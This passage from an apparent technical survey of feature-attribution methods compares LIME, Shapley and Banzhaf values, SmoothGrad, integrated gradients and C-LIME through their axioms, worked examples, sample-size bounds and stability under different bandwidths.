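The default text kernel gives more weight to small deletions. For a ten-word text, it puts 22% of the total weight on texts with one word missing and only 0.5% on texts with nine missing. The Shapley kernel puts about 20% of its finite weight on each of these groups. Text LIME at its default settings therefore resembles the Shapley regression for small changes to the text, but texts with only a word or two left have almost no effect on its fit.

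### All the scores for the zebra image

The next table gives the exact scores for the zebra image. The last two columns give each linear model's prediction for the fully grey image, where the classifier outputs 0.1, and for the original, where it outputs 0.9. RISE has no predictions to list because it does not fit a linear model.

| Method | Each zebra segment | Grass | Sum of all four | Prediction, all grey | Prediction, original |
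|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One component alone | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Shapley value | 0.267 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| RISE | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3.5 | – | – |
| Image LIME, bandwidth 0.25 | 0.049 | −0.005 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

A zebra segment makes a difference only when the other two are missing. Occlusion never tests this case because it removes only one component at a time, whereas adding one component with all the others missing tests only this case. The Banzhaf value gives this case a quarter of the weight, since each of the other two segments is missing half the time. The Shapley value gives it a third, because a segment is the first of the three zebra segments in a third of all orders.

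RISE gives each zebra segment a score of 0.9 because the output is always 0.9 when at least one zebra segment is visible. It gives the grass 0.8, the average output over all 16 masks, because the grass doesn't affect the output.

LIME's low scores follow from the comparison rule. For a zebra segment and the grass, the set T can contain neither of the other two zebra segments, either one, or both. Only the empty T produces a difference in output, and it has the weight of a mask with three segments missing, which is 0.135. The weights of the four sets add up to 2.01. The difference between the two scores is therefore 0.8 × 0.135/2.01, or 0.054, which matches the table.

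### Which rules the scores obey

Game theorists compare methods like these by their *axioms*, rules that the scores should obey for every set function. Covert and colleagues list several for the Shapley value, including these:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to u(D) − u(∅).
- Symmetry: two components that make the same marginal contribution to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a component that never changes the output gets zero.
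- Additivity: if one set function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

The Shapley value is the only method that satisfies all four. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts from functions that equal 1 when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy rule gives components outside the group a score of zero, and symmetry and efficiency give each member of a group of size k a score of 1/k. Any set function is a weighted sum of these functions plus a constant, so additivity fixes the scores for every other function.

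For the zebra, "at least one of three" equals the sum of the three single-segment functions, minus the three pair functions, plus the function for all three. Each segment appears in one single-segment function, two pair functions and the function for all three, so its share is 1 − 2 × 1/2 + 1/3 = 1/3, and a third of 0.8 is 0.267.

All the methods in the next table satisfy additivity if LIME is run without a penalty or component selection. They differ on the other three axioms.

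| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | no | yes | yes |
| One component alone | no | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf value | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes |
| RISE | no | yes | no |
| LIME, images and text | no | yes | no |
| LIME, tables | no | not always | yes |

The first four methods are *probabilistic values*, meaning that a component's score is a weighted average of its marginal contributions. If those contributions are all zero, so is the score. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that every probabilistic value satisfies additivity and the dummy rule, but not necessarily symmetry or efficiency.

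The score for grass shows that image LIME breaks the dummy rule. This happens because LIME's kernel does not keep components independent. In the zebra image, the correlation between any two segments in the weighted sample is about −0.1.

In their table of axioms, Sarpong and Commey do not list LIME as satisfying symmetry. Covert and colleagues prove that symmetry holds for the exact fit if the weights depend only on the number of components and the penalty treats all coefficients alike. Random variation in a finite sample breaks it. Tabular LIME can break it even in the exact fit. It keeps a common category more often than a rare one, so two categorical columns with identical roles in the model can get different scores.

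Efficiency requires infinite weight on both the empty set and the full set. LIME's kernel gives the original input a weight of only 1 and the fully altered input much less, so its scores do not generally add up to the change in output.

### Whether scores should add up

Covert and colleagues argue that the Shapley value gives the most complete explanation, partly because it divides the whole change in output among the components, a property called efficiency. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, go further and call efficiency the critical property for explanation. For the zebra image, an efficient method assigns all of the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 to the components. Banzhaf scores leave 0.2 of that rise unassigned, and LIME's scores leave 0.66.

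But the Shapley value is not the only efficient score, and Il Idrissi and colleagues describe large families of others. In one family, each component's score is its average marginal contribution when components are added in a random order, and the user chooses how likely each order is. If segment 1 of the zebra image always came first, it would get 0.8 and the others nothing, and the scores would still be efficient.

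Il Idrissi and colleagues also give an example in which the Shapley value gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use. The model adds two independent features, x₁ and x₂, and ignores a third, x₃, which is correlated with x₁. The set function is the share of the output's variance that the known features explain. If the correlation is 0.8, the Shapley values are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16. Another efficient method, proportional marginal effects, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both lists add up to 1, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer either. They conclude that choosing the set function matters more than choosing how to summarise it.

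To satisfy efficiency, the Shapley regression must match the classifier exactly on the original input and the fully altered input, so it fits the masks in between less well. When only one zebra segment is visible in the zebra image, the classifier outputs 0.9, while the Shapley model predicts 0.37 and the Banzhaf model 0.7. Over all 16 masks, the root-mean-square error is 0.37 for the Shapley model and 0.20 for the Banzhaf model, which by construction has the smallest error possible for a linear model. The Banzhaf value is therefore the better choice for predicting what happens when a random half of the input disappears.

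The Banzhaf value has its own version of efficiency, called *2-efficiency*, which means that if two components merge into one, the merged component's score is the sum of their separate scores. If we merge two zebra segments, the merged segment has a Banzhaf value of 0.4, which is 0.2 + 0.2. Its Shapley value is also 0.4, but the two separate Shapley values add up to 0.53. 2-efficiency looks useful for images, where the boundaries between superpixels are somewhat arbitrary, but it applies only to the merged pair. The third zebra segment's Banzhaf value doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, although the segment itself hasn't changed. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) warns against comparing scores from different groupings for this reason.

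Many users need only the ranking of features, so it matters less to them whether the scores add up. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that Banzhaf values often rank features much as Shapley values do and are convenient to compute for tree models. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that the Shapley value, despite its axioms, is unreliable for finding the order of components that raises the output fastest as they are added. It traces this to the linearity axiom, which the Banzhaf value also satisfies, so dropping the efficiency axiom would not solve the problem.

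## When LIME agrees with gradient-based attributions

LIME, occlusion, Banzhaf values and Shapley values all depend only on the model's outputs for inputs with parts removed. Gradient methods use the model's derivatives instead. The two approaches can still give the same scores, depending mostly on which altered inputs they use. If LIME adds small random noise to the input, its scores match gradients averaged over the same noise. If it replaces whole segments, as the image version does, its scores are closer to gradients averaged along the path from the fully altered image to the original.

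### Three ways to use a gradient

The simplest gradient method uses the gradient itself as the explanation:

score(i) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example of how this can fail. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient attribution for x is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Network outputs often flatten out, or *saturate*, like this when predictions are made with high confidence.

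Gradients of image classifiers are also noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed an image so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. Their remedy, *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

score(i) = (1/n) · Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂xᵢ

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad reports that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little visible difference. These findings come from judging the maps by eye, and a cleaner map is not necessarily more accurate.

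Averaging the gradients over the noise gives the gradient of the model's average output over that noise. SmoothGrad therefore describes a blurred version of the model, and *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups it with other methods that explain a smooth surrogate. The noise can push pixels outside their valid range. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.95 exceeds 1 in 37% of copies when σ is 0.15. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range samples.

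*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*, which corresponds to efficiency for Shapley values. In practice, an average over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

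The next table compares the methods on the saturating function at x = 2.

| Method | Where it examines the function | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | at 2 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | around 2 | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | from 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Occlusion or LIME, replacement value 0 | at 0 and 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad scores 0.16 because 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1. Integrated gradients scores 2 × 0.5 = 1 because the distance is 2 and the average slope is 0.5, with a slope of 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half. The first two scores are rates of change per unit of x, while the last two are total changes in output.

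Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness for four other sets of axioms. As with Shapley values, a uniqueness proof helps only users who have reason to want its axioms.

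### Gaussian noise turns LIME into SmoothGrad

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a variant of LIME for continuous inputs, which they call C-LIME. It draws samples a from a bell curve centred on x, with covariance matrix Σ, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs f(a). They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected scores when they use the same noise:

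scores = Σ⁻¹ · cov(a, f(a))

So a user who can only query a model can estimate SmoothGrad's scores without computing a single gradient.

The proof is short for one feature with noise of variance σ². As in the derivation of the Banzhaf value, the fitted coefficient is a covariance divided by a variance:

slope = cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

If p is the density of the bell curve, then (a − x) · p(a) = −σ² · p′(a). Substituting this into the covariance and integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to f:

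cov(a, f(a)) = −σ² ∫ f(a) p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a) p(a) da

This is *Stein's lemma*. The last integral is the average derivative over the noise, so dividing by σ² gives SmoothGrad.

For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the plain gradient is 3. With σ = 0.5, SmoothGrad averages 3a² over the perturbed inputs a, which gives 3 × (1 + 0.25) = 3.75. C-LIME divides the covariance of a and a³, which is 0.9375, by the variance of a, which is 0.25, and also gives 3.75. As σ shrinks, both scores approach the plain gradient.

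Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but the integration by parts requires a function without jumps. Suppose f is 0 below x = 0 and 1 above it. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad gives a score of 0. C-LIME with σ = 1 gives 0.40 at x = 0, because the outputs rise with the input. C-LIME can therefore explain decision trees, whose outputs change only at such jumps, while SmoothGrad can't.

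C-LIME differs from the standard package in several ways:

- It adds noise to the raw numbers instead of removing components or cutting columns into ranges.
- It needs no proximity kernel, because the bell curve already concentrates the samples around x.
- It has no penalty and no limit on the number of features. A ridge penalty would change Σ⁻¹ to (Σ + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. With equal, independent noise on every feature, this shrinks all scores by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.
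- Its scores are rates of change, whereas standard LIME estimates the effect of keeping a component instead of removing it.

The theorem therefore does not apply to LIME as most people run it. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, generalise LIME so that standard LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient are all special cases with different sampling distributions and weights. Standard LIME samples only the corners of a box that has the original input at one corner and the fully altered input at the opposite one. Tan and colleagues found that, for photographs, the samples were on average about 0.7 times as far from the original as an all-zero image was.

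The equivalence also gives C-LIME a guarantee that standard LIME lacks. If the length of the gradient never exceeds G and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, then for two inputs x and y

difference between their expected scores ≤ (G/σ) × distance between x and y

With G = 1 and σ = 0.5, for example, the scores for inputs 0.1 apart differ by at most 0.2. Tabular LIME has no such guarantee, because its scores can jump at a bin boundary. (Agarwal and colleagues give the bound with 2σ instead of σ, but their proof drops a factor of 2. For f(x) = |x|, the score changes at a rate of 0.80/σ at zero, which exceeds their limit of 0.5/σ.) More noise tightens the bound but smooths the model more, so a stable explanation may leave out the local behaviour the user asked about.

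Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small neural networks trained on simulated data, the finances of Polish companies and visits to online shops. With 100 samples, the two methods' scores were already close. SmoothGrad converged faster than C-LIME, and its scores changed less when the input changed slightly. One reason is that each gradient gives SmoothGrad a number for every feature, whereas each query gives C-LIME a single output. Their bounds on the number of samples needed grow with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME.

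### Image LIME and integrated gradients

The image version of LIME agrees with a different gradient method. Garreau and Mardaoui start from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The segments do not interact in such a model, so each one's LIME score is the change in output from keeping it instead of replacing it:

score(segment) = Σ over its pixels of weight × (pixel − replacement)

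For example, a segment might have two pixels with brightness 0.9 and 0.5, to which a linear model gives weights 2 and −1. With a black fill (value 0), the segment's score is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. With LIME's default fill, the segment's average brightness of 0.7, the score is 2 × 0.2 − 1 × (−0.2) = 0.6. If both weights were 2, the default fill would give a score of 0, because the two differences cancel. So LIME's default fill gives a score of 0 to any segment that affects a linear model only through its overall brightness.

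The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so the formula is also the gradient multiplied by the change in each pixel, summed over the segment. For other models, Garreau and Mardaoui wanted a linear approximation that would hold between the original image and the fully replaced one. They used the average gradient along the line between the two images rather than the gradient at the original, where the network may have saturated. Putting this average into the formula gives integrated gradients, summed over each segment, with LIME's replacement image as the baseline.

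They then compared these sums with LIME's scores on 1,000 small images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset and 1,000 larger photographs from an ImageNet competition. They again used the Jaccard coefficient, here the number of segments on both lists of top segments divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of five segments chosen at random from 60, the coefficient would average 0.05.

| Images | Network | Accuracy | Overlap of top five | Overlap of top ten |
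|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 layer | 35% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers | 67% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 layers | 69% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 layers | 70% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 90% | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet121 | 92% | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 94% | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the lists share about 2.6 of their five segments, which is well above chance but too little for one method to replace the other. The network with near-perfect agreement is wrong about two images in three. Depth may not explain the whole decline, since the deepest networks also used different images. Using the same replacement image for both methods also favoured agreement. Agreement would probably be lower between default LIME and integrated gradients with a black baseline.

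The scores differed considerably even where the lists overlapped. The segments that did not match were often close together in the picture. Garreau and Mardaoui did not test which method's explanations were better. They point out that 20 gradients take much less computing time than LIME's 1,000 queries, if a gradient takes about as long as a query.

The link between LIME and gradient-based attributions does not hold for random forests. A forest averages many decision trees, so its output is constant except at thresholds, where it jumps. If a tree outputs 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise, the gradient is zero everywhere between 0 and 1 except at 0.5. Integrated gradients therefore gives x a score of 0, although the output rises from 0 to 1. Completeness fails because it requires a continuous function. LIME compares the outputs at x = 0 and x = 1 and gives x a score of 1.

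### What happens between the masks

The two methods can also differ on smooth models because gradients depend on partly altered inputs, which LIME never tries. Suppose the segments of the zebra image can fade to grey, with t = 1 for an original segment and t = 0 for a grey one, and suppose the classifier's output is

f = 0.1 + 0.8 · [1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)(1 − t₃)]

This matches the original zebra classifier on all 16 masks. The derivative for segment 1 is 0.8 · (1 − t₂)(1 − t₃). At the original image it is 0, which equals the occlusion score. With every segment half faded, it is 0.2, which equals the Banzhaf value. Its average along the line from grey to the original is 0.267, which is the integrated gradients score and equals the Shapley value. LIME with its default settings gives segment 1 a score of about 0.05.

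This match between gradients and the mask-based scores holds because the output changes linearly as one segment fades and the others stay fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where the match fails, using the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the minimum is always x₁, so integrated gradients assigns scores of 1 and 0. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5, because the output is 0 unless both numbers take their input values.

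Like min(x₁, x₂), the function x₁x₂/3 outputs 1 when both numbers are present and 0 for the other three masks. LIME, occlusion and Shapley values therefore cannot distinguish the two functions. Integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂ for the minimum, but 0.5 to each for the product. The scores for the minimum reflect that a small increase in x₁ raises the output and a small increase in x₂ does not. But they don't show that removing x₂ would bring the output down to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

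### Eight methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight methods as ways of approximating f near the input with a linear model. The methods differ in the altered inputs they use (the *neighbourhood*) and in what the linear model has to match (the *loss*).

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
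| LIME | components removed, with LIME's proximity weights | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | components removed, with the Shapley kernel | outputs |
| Occlusion | one component removed at a time | drops in output |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | gradients |
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise added, shrinking to nothing | gradients |
| Integrated gradients | whole input multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | gradients |
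| Gradient × input | whole input multiplied by a number close to 1 | gradients |

For the last four methods, the loss is the squared difference between the gradients of f and those of the linear model. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the best-fitting one has a gradient equal to the average gradient of f over the neighbourhood. Any average solves some least-squares problem, so calling these methods approximations is partly a relabelling. The scheme is still useful because it lets us compare the methods' neighbourhoods.

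The agreement between LIME and gradient-based attributions does not cover some popular methods, including DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation. These methods change the rules for passing derivatives back through a network, so two networks with identical outputs can receive different explanations.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best surrogate in the family G. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). To prove this, they find the input where the explanation's error is largest and build the second neighbourhood along the line from x to that input. The error there is at least d(f, G) because no surrogate in G has a worst error below d(f, G).

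The saturating function is an example. On the range from 0 to 3, the best straight line is off by at most 1/3, so d(f, G) is 1/3 if the error is the absolute difference. Around x = 2, the flat line g = 1 fits perfectly in a neighbourhood that goes no lower than x = 1, but its error is 1 in a neighbourhood that extends down to 0.

The theorem shows that no linear explanation of a non-linear model is accurate everywhere. But the second neighbourhood may extend too far from the input to count as local, and the explanation needs to be inaccurate at only one point in it. The theorem therefore does not show that two neighbourhoods a user might reasonably choose must lead to different explanations.

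Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods by *model recovery*, the rule that if f is linear, the explanation should return its weights. Suppose f = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5). The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 3 and 1, so they pass. With a replacement value of 0, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input all return 3 and 5, which are the weights multiplied by the inputs. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three methods for continuous data.

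This example shows that the rule can decide little. A user can see from the scores 3 and 1 which feature has the larger effect per unit of change, while 3 and 5 divide the output of 8 between the features. Both pairs describe the model correctly. Smilkov and colleagues consider weight times input a sensible measure of a feature's contribution to a linear score, although multiplying by the input also means that a black pixel with the value 0 always scores 0. Han and colleagues themselves note that a slight change to the loss would let the other five methods satisfy the rule for linear models. The rule also does not help a user choose between a small and a large σ for SmoothGrad, because both satisfy it for a linear model and no linear surrogate can recover a non-linear f.

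A second, stronger argument against removing components from continuous data is that LIME never evaluates the model between the input and its replacement value. For example, f(x) = sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and the replacement value 0, so LIME's score is 0 for any choice of weights, although the slope at x = 1 is about −3.1. Integrated gradients from 0 also gives 0, because its scores must add up to the change in output.

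Han and colleagues tested the methods on home loan applications and on data about life expectancy in different countries. For a neural network trained on the life expectancy data, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient gave similar explanations. LIME formed another group with KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input, although the last two use gradients. The researchers then altered the features that each method ranked as least important, where a smaller change in the prediction counts as a better result. LIME's group did best when they set those features to zero, while SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise. Such a test can therefore favour methods that alter features in the same way as the test does.

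*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends this view by applying perturbation, gradients and linear approximation to training examples and internal parts of a model as well as input features. Sarpong and Commey classify methods by their set function, baseline, path, perturbation distribution and rule for passing scores back through a network. They trace much of the disagreement between methods to these choices, and cite a study by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

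Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that a feature is informative. Suppose one sensor measures temperature plus an error, and another measures only the error. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The gradient gives the second sensor a weight of −1, and LIME and integrated gradients also give it a non-zero score unless its reading equals the replacement value. The scores correctly describe the model, but the second reading alone contains no information about the temperature. Such inputs are called *suppressor variables*. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can assign importance to them.

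### A comparison on a small transformer

For one simple text model, researchers have derived formulas for both kinds of explanation. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single layer. It classifies reviews as positive or negative. Transformers combine information from different words through *attention*, which gives each word t a positive weight αₜ, with all the weights adding up to 1. In the simplest case, the output is

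f = Σ αₜ · cₜ

where cₜ is the word's contribution before weighting, which can be positive or negative. Some researchers use the attention weights themselves as an explanation. The table compares them with the other two methods. Here sₜ is the raw attention score, from which the network computes αₜ, and h marks the placeholder that LIME puts in place of a removed word.

| Method | Score of word t |
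|---|---|
| Attention | αₜ |
| Gradient × input | αₜcₜ + αₜsₜ(cₜ − f) |
| Text LIME | approximately proportional to αₜcₜ − αₕcₕ |

Gradient × input and LIME share the term αₜcₜ, the product of a word's attention weight and its contribution. If a word has an attention weight of 0.4 and a contribution of −2, this term is −0.8, which correctly counts against a positive review. The attention weight alone is 0.4 whether the contribution is −2, 0 or 2. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues examined, every method gave the word "questionable" a large score, but only LIME and gradient × input marked it as negative.

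The remaining terms explain why the two methods still differ. Changing a word slightly also changes how much attention it receives, which produces the second term for gradient × input. LIME replaces the word completely, so its score depends on how the network processes the placeholder. If the placeholder's weighted contribution equals the word's, LIME's score is close to zero, even if the word contributes a lot to the output.

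The LIME formula assumes long texts, a large bandwidth and no repeated words, but in experiments it also matched LIME's scores well on reviews with some repetition. Neither formula applies directly to a network with many layers, where approximation errors can build up across layers.

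## How the neighbourhood and the number of samples change the answer

The formulas that connect LIME with Banzhaf values and gradients describe the scores LIME would give after an unlimited number of queries. A real run makes a few hundred or a few thousand, so its scores depend partly on which masks it happens to draw. In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran LIME three times on the same photograph, using 100 altered images each time, and got three noticeably different explanations. On their computer, 100 images already took about 20 seconds.

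More queries reduce this sampling noise, but not the variation that comes from the choice of neighbourhood. Changing the bandwidth, the replacement value or the number of bins changes what LIME estimates about the model, so the explanation can differ however many samples LIME uses.

### How fast the scores settle

For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's scores approach a fixed limit as the number of samples n grows. Suppose the size of the model's output never exceeds C, each column has p bins, and the fit has no penalty. Then for any tolerance ε and probability η,

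P(distance between the fitted scores and their limit ≥ ε) ≤ η

as long as n is at least

2¹⁵ · C² · d⁷ · p⁸ · e^(2/ν²) · log(8d/η) / (c⁴ᵈ · ε²), where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · e^(−1/(2ν²))

The theorem also sets a second minimum for n, which is lower at ordinary settings. For a model that outputs a probability, a table with ten columns and the default settings, the first minimum is about 3 × 10²⁰ samples to get within 0.1 of the limit with 95% probability. With twenty columns, it would be about 120 times as high. Reducing the bandwidth from its default of 2.4 to 0.5 would multiply the ten-column figure by about 2 × 10²⁰.

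Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem for text has the same form, with a sample size that grows as d⁹ · e^(10/ν²) / ε². At the default bandwidth of ν = 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 3 × 10⁶⁹.

In practice, LIME needs far fewer samples than these worst-case guarantees require. When Garreau and von Luxburg ran tabular LIME 100 times on linear models with 10 and 20 columns, 5,000 samples per run were enough for the scores to match the predicted limits. The theorems prove that a limit exists and give a formula for it, but they don't help in choosing how many samples to draw.

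Still, small bandwidths and many components call for more samples. In the simplest case, a LIME score is the covariance between a component's presence and the model's output, divided by the variance of that presence. With a small bandwidth, nearly all the weight falls on samples that keep the component, so the variance is small. If samples without the component carry only 1% of the weight, the variance is 0.0099, and an error of 0.001 in the covariance becomes an error of about 0.1 in the score.

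Adding components makes nearby samples rarer. In a table with five columns, about 78 of 5,000 samples have at most one column outside its original range. With ten columns, the expected number is 0.15, so most runs contain none.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a simplified version of LIME for tabular data and showed that, for linear models, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples.

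### Samples that miss the neighbourhood

Nearby samples are even rarer for images, because image LIME removes each superpixel with probability 1/2. With 50 superpixels, the chance that a mask removes exactly one is 50/2⁵⁰, or about one in 22 trillion. About 97% of the masks remove between 18 and 32 superpixels, and only one in 84,000 removes ten or fewer.

Text LIME does not have this problem because it first draws the number of words to delete. With 5,000 samples of a text that has 50 distinct words, it deletes each word on its own about twice.

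### How small weights let the penalty take over

Tan and colleagues trace much of image LIME's instability to its weights. In their experiments they measured Euclidean distance between masks, which they say the original LIME paper recommends for images. A mask with k components removed then has the weight

π(z) = e^(−k/σ²)

With σ = 0.25, each removed component multiplies a sample's weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. If an image has 20 superpixels, then of 1,000 random masks, the one closest to the original image typically removes three superpixels, so its weight is about 10⁻²¹.

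Weights this small would not matter in ordinary least squares, where only their relative sizes count. But LIME's ridge penalty does not shrink along with them. For a surrogate with a single component and no intercept, the penalty λ multiplies the coefficient by

S / (S + λ)

where S is the total weight of the samples that keep the component. If 500 samples with a weight of 0.5 keep it, S is 250, and a penalty of 1 lowers the score by 0.4%. If S is 10⁻²¹, the score is practically zero. What remains of the ranking depends on the few masks that happened to land closest to the original.

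Garreau and von Luxburg saw the same effect on tabular data, where the scores for a wine dataset fell to zero as the bandwidth shrank. They describe zero as the limit of the exact fit, but their formula for linear models does not contain the bandwidth, so the penalty is the more likely cause.

In Tan and colleagues' tests, removing the penalty made the scores only slightly more stable, because a few nearby masks cannot determine dozens of coefficients. Removing the proximity weights helped more, but it also changes what the scores measure.

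The problem depends heavily on the distance measure. With the cosine distance that the package uses by default for images, a mask with half its superpixels missing has a weight of 0.50, and the penalty hardly matters. This dependence probably helps explain why measurements of LIME's stability differ so much. Tan and colleagues compared the top 20 superpixels across ten runs and found an average Jaccard coefficient of only about 0.4 at σ = 0.25, even with more than 2,000 samples. For an image with 50 superpixels, two random lists of 20 would score about 0.25. Plain LIME scored 0.89 in the test by Lindl and colleagues, but that test used a different measure.

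### Moving the weight into the sampling

Tan and colleagues' remedy, *GLIME-Binomial*, draws nearby masks more often instead of giving them more weight. With Euclidean distance, LIME's effective weighting is

(1/2)ᵈ · e^(−k/σ²)

This is a product with one factor per component, ½ for each component that stays and ½ · e^(−1/σ²) for each one removed. Drawing every component independently, and keeping it with probability

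q = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

gives each mask the same total influence, so the samples no longer need weights. Without a penalty, the scores approach the same limit as LIME's. But every query now counts equally, and the squared errors are large enough to outweigh the penalty.

For 50 superpixels and σ = 0.5, this scheme removes each superpixel with probability 1.8%. About 37% of the masks remove exactly one superpixel, compared with one in 22 trillion under LIME's own sampling.

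Tan and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the number of samples needed. In the appendix version, the bound for standard LIME is larger by a factor of 2⁴ᵈ, which is about 10²⁴ for 20 components. Because both are upper bounds, the ratio does not show that LIME needs that many more samples.

The next table gives the stability of three methods with 1,024 samples, measured by the overlap of the top 20 superpixels. The Gaussian version adds noise to the pixels instead of removing superpixels. ALIME (Shankaranarayana and Runje, 2019) weights samples by a distance that a neural network has learned. The second column follows from the formula for q.

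| σ | Chance that GLIME-Binomial removes a superpixel | GLIME-Binomial | Gaussian version | ALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0000001 | 0.998 | 0.911 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.772 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.725 | 0.915 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.661 | 0.910 | 0.640 |

The near-perfect 0.998 is probably meaningless. At σ = 0.25 and with 50 superpixels, more than 99% of runs would consist of 1,024 copies of the unchanged image. The regression then has no variation to fit, and the same superpixels rank highest only because the program breaks ties the same way each time. The figures for σ = 0.5 and above are better evidence. The Gaussian version is still more stable there, but the benefit is smaller, and its scores are close to SmoothGrad's and measure something different from the effect of removing superpixels.

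### Scores that change sign

Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" in one text against the bandwidth. The score was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the default of 0.25 is close to where the sign changes. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar reversal for one column of the wine data. Both pairs note that there is no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

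An invented example shows how a sign can change. Suppose a classifier estimates how positive a review is, and the review contains the phrase "not bad". While "not" is present, the word "bad" raises the output by 0.1, because "not bad" is mild praise. Without "not", it lowers the output by 0.3. If the sampling keeps each word independently with probability q, the score of "bad" is

0.1q − 0.3(1 − q) = 0.4q − 0.3

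The score is 0.06 in a narrow neighbourhood (q = 0.9) and −0.1 in a wide one (q = 0.5). Both are correct, and more samples would only make each more precise.

Users can check for such reversals without querying the model again, because the bandwidth affects only how the samples are weighted. They can refit the surrogate to the same outputs at several bandwidths and see which signs and rankings stay the same. This works less well for very narrow kernels, since the sample may contain no masks close enough to the original.

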